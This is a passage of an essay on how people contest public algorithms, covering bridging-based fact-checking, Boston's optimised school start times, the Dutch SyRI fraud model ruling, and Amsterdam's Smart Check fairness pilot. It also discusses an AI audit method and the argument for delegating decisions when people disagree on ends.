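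Partisan refusal to accept certain corrections could explain NewsGuard's election figure, but so could slow ratings and a shortage of notes. The Straits Times reports that, according to researchers, community fact-checking works best on clear topics and can be affected by partisan bias. A more direct test would have experts check notes that dealt with contested claims and received plenty of ratings but never appeared. The experts would not know how each camp had voted. Laprevotte's comparison cannot replace this test because it also relied on what raters found helpful.

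People can also fake or block agreement. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters, acting together, suppressed helpful notes they targeted, and research showing that raters can pose as members of the other camp. Nobody has yet formally stated what such bridging algorithms guarantee.

On present evidence, a displayed note is probably accurate, but the absence of a note is little evidence of whether a post is true. Bridging therefore suits some of the town's decisions better than others. The council could use it to choose a summary of the pilot study that residents on both sides consider fair. But if the pilot supported M1 and the forty residents who believe M2 rejected any summary that reported this, the council would publish nothing about the result. The residents would then have to choose between the methods without the evidence most likely to settle their dispute.

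## Disputes over public algorithms

Wikipedia's editors could halt the Wikimedia Foundation's AI summaries because the encyclopedia depends on their work. Parents and benefit claimants have less power over the public bodies that serve them. When they object to an algorithm, they usually have to protest, sue or persuade elected representatives.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's school district worked with researchers at MIT on new start times for its 125 schools. Staggered start times save money because the same bus can serve several schools in a morning. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, report that 74% of the city's high-school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to poor sleep and lower achievement among teenagers. Economically disadvantaged students were more likely than others to start before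 7:30.

The district first asked parents and staff to score each possible start time from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0, then averaged them, giving parents twice the weight of staff. This approach is a form of preference satisfaction, and it gave the district little guidance. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the city's School Committee, concluded that there was no consensus even within schools. Raising the average score by one point could require dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

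The rescaling also hid how much was at stake for each person. A parent who would lose a job over an early start and one who would like more sleep both had scores running from 0 to 1. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so the average under-represented these students.

The district therefore put preferences about times aside and looked for broader goals. Its consultations suggested four: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and spending the savings on classrooms. It also wanted to pursue these goals equitably. The optimiser expressed each goal α as a cost c^α and looked for the schedule that minimised the weighted total

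Σ_α η_α Σ_S Σ_S′ c^α(S, t_S, S′, t_S′)

Here t_S is the start time of school S, and η_α is the weight that the district gives to goal α. Some terms depend on one school, such as a penalty for a high school that starts at 7:30. Others depend on a pair of schools, because one bus can serve both only if their times fit together. There were far too many schedules to compare them all, so the program picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding the other schools' times fixed, and repeated this until it found no further improvement.

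Bertsimas and his co-authors explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. The schedule the district chose would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated it would also free as much as $18 million for classrooms. The School Committee unanimously approved a policy based on these goals, and in December 2017 the district published every school's new time.

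### Why Boston dropped the schedule

The new schedule changed the start times of 84% of schools, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that the Henderson School, which teaches many children with medical needs, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One father there already needed almost two hours to get his three-year-old daughter ready, because she depends on a feeding tube and travels with a nurse. At another school, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and a parent expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care.

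Many of the protesting parents supported later starts for high schools but objected to what the schedule would do to their own mornings and afternoons. The model could have accounted for this with a penalty for any start time that differed from a school's current one, since limiting change was one of the goals that Bertsimas and colleagues explored with the district. Changes to the bus routes had already saved about $5 million a year by removing 50 buses, or $100,000 a bus. Suppose that moving a school with 300 families to a 7:15 start saves two more buses, or about $667 per family each year. If the average family has to spend more than that a year on childcare, the move costs families more than it saves the district, but an optimiser that gives disruption too little weight will still recommend it.

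Equity was also disputed. The Regulatory Review reports that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00 under the new schedule. Under the old one, the highest share was 39%, among white students. The Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups replied in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* that distributing changes equally is not the same as equity. Parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so a school day that ends at 1:55 is harder for them. The groups also said that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the district's figures covered students of all ages, including the high-school students who gained most.

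Part of the dispute was factual. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, said research showed that younger children do better when they start earlier, while the civil-rights groups said no research supported starting them at 7:15. Even if younger children do better with earlier starts, 7:15 could still be too early.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the schedule. Chang withdrew it on 22 December, about two weeks after publishing it. He wrote that the changes "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", in a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The district kept the more efficient bus routes and, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, the policy listing its goals. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public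 Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, issued afterwards, shows that the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee still supported later high-school starts.

An essay in The Regulatory Review quotes Joichi Ito of MIT, who thought people would have considered the new schedule better overall if they had understood its goals. The essay also acknowledges that too many families may have found the change unacceptable no matter how well the district explained it. The second explanation fits the protests better, because many of the parents who objected already agreed with the main goal.

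### SyRI's secret risk model

The Dutch government used SyRI ("system risk indication") to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains how it worked. Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax service pooled their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign. If someone's total passed a threshold, the agency restored their name and sent their data to government analysts, who decided whether to issue a risk report. The authorities could then investigate that person.

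The government told the court that rarer warning signs could earn more points, but rarity alone is not evidence of fraud. One official example was a person with several lock-up garages and several newly registered vehicles. If 1% of honest claimants and 1% of fraudulent ones fit that description, fitting it does not make someone more likely to be a fraud. Outsiders could not check for such mistakes because the government kept the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

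Several civil-rights organisations sued over SyRI, and a trade union joined them. They did not dispute the end. They agreed that social security was a pillar of Dutch society, and the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. They argued that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court rejected this, partly because European case law does not require a government to show beforehand that such a measure works.

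The government lost because of its method. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to be proportionate to its purpose. Because the model was secret, the court could not verify that SyRI's interference was proportionate. The authorities did not have to tell people about risk reports on them, and the court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against such a report. No independent body checked in advance whether a project needed all the data it used. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation on SyRI had no binding effect.

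The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would connect fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this, because it had not seen the model. It did not find that SyRI discriminated or that it did not work, though some accounts read the judgment that way.

The court also declared inadmissible the claims of two individuals and of the National Client Participation Council, which represents people who use the benefit agencies. Four other organisations had their claims heard and succeeded in ending SyRI. They did not learn how it had scored anyone, because the court refused their request to make the government disclose the risk models for two projects. It said they could seek disclosure through the administrative courts.

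According to Privacy First, one of the successful claimants, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case. Vervloesem (2020) notes in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* that major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State had not stopped the government from introducing SyRI.

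SyRI failed to meet the five conditions for public-interest AI largely because secrecy kept outsiders from helping to design the system or checking its results. If the ministry had brought in researchers and critics early, it might have redesigned SyRI or abandoned it sooner. That is plausible but untested, and Amsterdam's experience suggests that openness does not guarantee a working system.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

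Amsterdam set out to build a fairer system, Smart Check, for checking applications for social assistance. The city's stated aim was to protect vulnerable citizens, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to the Pulitzer Center's summary of a report in the newspaper *Trouw*. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, Smart Check used 15 data points to label an application as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the label. The city had trained the model on historical data, so the model could learn any bias in earlier investigations.

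A city that wants a public algorithm to be fair has to decide what should be equal across groups. In a hypothetical example, a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigation and 10% of those that don't, for both men and women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Applications that need investigation | 100 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 45 |
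| Chance that a sound application is flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all applications flagged | 20% | 15% |
| Share of flagged applications that are sound | 40% | 60% |

Men and women with sound applications are equally likely to be investigated. But the city investigates more men, and a larger share of the women it investigates have done nothing wrong. Changing the model to equalise either of the last two rows would make the risk for sound applications unequal, unless the model also became better at finding the right cases in one of the groups. People who all want an unbiased system can therefore disagree about which version is unbiased.

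The city tested Smart Check on live applications from April to July 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center's account of an investigation by *Trouw*, Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, the system was still not fair and effective in the pilot. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* adds that the model at first wrongly flagged too many migrants and men and then, after corrections, too many Dutch nationals and women. The Digital Speaker is a marketing blog and weak evidence, but the pattern is possible because a correction that balances errors in old data may not balance them among new applicants.

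Openresearch.amsterdam reports that two parties in the city council asked for an extra technical session in March 2024 to discuss the evaluation and the model's bias. On 17 April the councillors agreed with the responsible alderman's decision to stop the project.

People on benefits also had a say through the Participation Council, a citizens' body concerned with work and income. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) says the council gave valuable input on the algorithm's design and use. Such a body can improve a system even if its members would still prefer the city not to use it. The council's members did not make the decision to stop.

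The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for accurate guesses. Officials and councillors who have never claimed benefits may make the same mistake.

### What people objected to

| Objection | Boston | SyRI | Smart Check |
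|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Starting at 7:15 will not help young children | The projects caught too little fraud | The pilot found it ineffective |
| Unacceptable method | A computer should not arrange family life | Secret profiling invades privacy | Many benefit recipients reject AI in welfare decisions |
| Unequal burden | Early finishes are hardest for low-wage parents | The government searched only "problem districts" | Wrongful flags may fall more on some groups |
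| Disputed meaning of the end | Does equity mean equal start times or equal hardship? | Little dispute, since both sides accepted the aim | Which errors should a fair system make equal? |
| Lack of standing | Families first saw the schedule when it was nearly final | People did not know they had been profiled | Claimants could advise but not decide |

More accurate forecasts would resolve only the dispute in the first row. Even if the Boston school district had proved that later starts help teenagers, it would still have faced objections from parents who had to pay for childcare. The SyRI claimants would have had much the same privacy case against a model that identified many more fraudsters, though the court might have weighed the benefits differently.

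### Ways to contest an objective

A public body can publish its objective and weights. Boston partly did this by making its goals public and holding 17 community meetings, but families learned how the goals would affect them only when the list of start times appeared. A more useful consultation would have shown several complete schedules, such as one in which no elementary school started before 7:30, and the number of extra buses each would need. People could then have argued about the weights by comparing their effects.

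Publication is harder for fraud detection, because some people would use a published model to avoid being caught. The Hague court did not rule out secrecy if other legal safeguards made up for it. For instance, an independent reviewer could inspect the model in confidence. Amsterdam disclosed several versions of Smart Check and data on its results after a public records request, which let journalists examine a system the city had already dropped.

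Individual appeals are good at correcting wrong data but usually do not change the objective. Someone flagged by mistake can show that an address is out of date, but this will not change how many points the model gives for a mismatch. Appeals also work badly when everyone's result depends on everyone else's. If the Henderson School had won back its 8:30 start, its buses might no longer have reached another school in time. WBUR reports that the district offered families letters to their employers and transfers to other schools, but no way to adjust a single school's time. The Regulatory Review proposes a tool that would show how such a change affects the rest of the system. A family could then dispute the weights by arguing that the change was worth those effects.

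A right to appeal may also do little to make a system acceptable. In the study that the Max Planck Society describes, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' basic rejection of AI. Representation before a system is deployed can address this kind of objection if the representatives may recommend against having any system.

In all three cases, the most effective power was the ability to stop the system. A superintendent used it in Boston, a court in The Hague, and an alderman and council in Amsterdam. People can support stopping a system without agreeing on why it is bad, so parents worried about childcare and civil-rights groups worried about equity could campaign for the same result.

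But stopping a system leaves the old arrangement in place, and that arrangement harms people too. Boston's disadvantaged high-school students kept starting school early, and they were less visible than the parents at the School Committee's meeting. The MIT researchers noticed that most critics there came from wealthier parts of the city, although groups representing minority families also opposed the schedule. The power to stop a system tends to favour people who benefit from the existing arrangement, unless whoever uses it must also produce an alternative by a fixed date.

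### The "Impact Matters!" audit

An outside audit could find problems before they reach a court or a council. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) propose one for AI projects, especially those that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability. They developed it over about eight months with Greenpeace and another non-profit organisation. The audit has three stages and takes place after a system is in use.

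1. *Preparation.* The project's owners agree to take part. The auditors study public information, ask for documents on funding, models and data, and consult independent experts in the field. They then adapt their questions to the project.
2. *Interviews.* The auditors hold at least four interviews, which cover 68 topics and 218 questions in total. They ask an organisational lead about the project's purpose, why it uses AI, who took part in decisions, how people can complain and what harm it might do. They ask a technical lead about the model's performance, the data, privacy, discrimination and energy use. If the case calls for it, they also interview users or people whom the system affects.
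3. *Assessment.* The auditors analyse the transcripts and documents and answer 32 assessment questions, grouped under headings such as governance, participation and environmental sustainability. They rate each answer on a five-step scale from red to green and publish the results as a chart.

The ratings do not add up to a single score. A project could be green on data quality and red on participation, and the public would have to decide how much each mattered. The audit is meant to give people material for a debate. Züger and colleagues say it cannot certify a project as being in the public interest.

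The trials so far have revealed more about the audit method than about the projects. In a trial run on a project at the researchers' own institution, some questions were hard to understand and the interviews did not flow well. Two full audits then showed mainly that even projects with similar aims, such as supporting democracy, need some questions of their own. Züger and her co-authors still consider the results comparable, because most questions and all the criteria stay the same. They plan to audit 15 projects but give no ratings from the first two. It is therefore too early to say whether the method finds problems the owners did not know about or leads anyone to fix them.

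The method also depends heavily on the owners' cooperation, because they must agree to the audit and their staff provide most of the evidence. A ministry that refused to show its risk model to a court would be unlikely to volunteer for an audit. Interviews with affected people are optional, but in Boston they were the people who could have explained what a 7:15 start would mean. For a contested public system, an auditor would need a legal right to see the model and a duty to hear from the people it affects.

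### Delegating because people disagree

Isaiah Berlin thought that machines could settle questions of means once people agreed on ends. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree on Ends* (2021), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Vincent Chiao argue instead that disagreement about ends is a reason to delegate decisions to machines. If officials disagree about what a task is for, the result of a case depends on which official handles it, so someone who deals with the system only once cannot predict the outcome. A machine that combines the officials' views would treat similar cases alike.

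Suppose ten officials review benefit applications. Six prioritize preventing fraud and would investigate a particular application, while four prioritize sparing vulnerable people and would approve it. An applicant assigned to an official at random has a 60% chance of being investigated, and two people with identical applications will be treated differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A system that follows the majority would investigate both, and a lawyer could tell them so in advance.

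This is a gain, but the applicants lose their 40% chance of a lenient official, and the minority's view of the task no longer affects any case like theirs. If the designer preserves the minority's influence by having the system approve 40% of such applications at random, the unpredictability returns. The designer has to choose between these and other rules for combining the officials' views, so the disagreement about ends becomes a disagreement about which rule to use.

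A machine's consistency also doesn't help people who cannot find out what it will do. SyRI may have given identical records identical scores, but nobody outside the government could have predicted them. When the criteria are public, a written rule that binds all ten officials might give applicants as much certainty as a machine would, at least if the rule is simple enough for people to apply. Officials can also change their minds when they hear a good argument or meet an unusual case, while a model trained on their past decisions keeps applying their old views until someone retrains it.

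The way people challenge decisions strengthens the argument. Ten officials with different priorities can treat applicants unfairly for years without anyone noticing a pattern, and a successful complaint about one doesn't change how the other nine decide. A single system has one objective, so one lawsuit or council vote can change how everyone is treated. But a bad objective also harms everyone at once until someone gets it changed. A community that disagrees about ends therefore has more reason to delegate if it can see the weights and has a practical way to change them.
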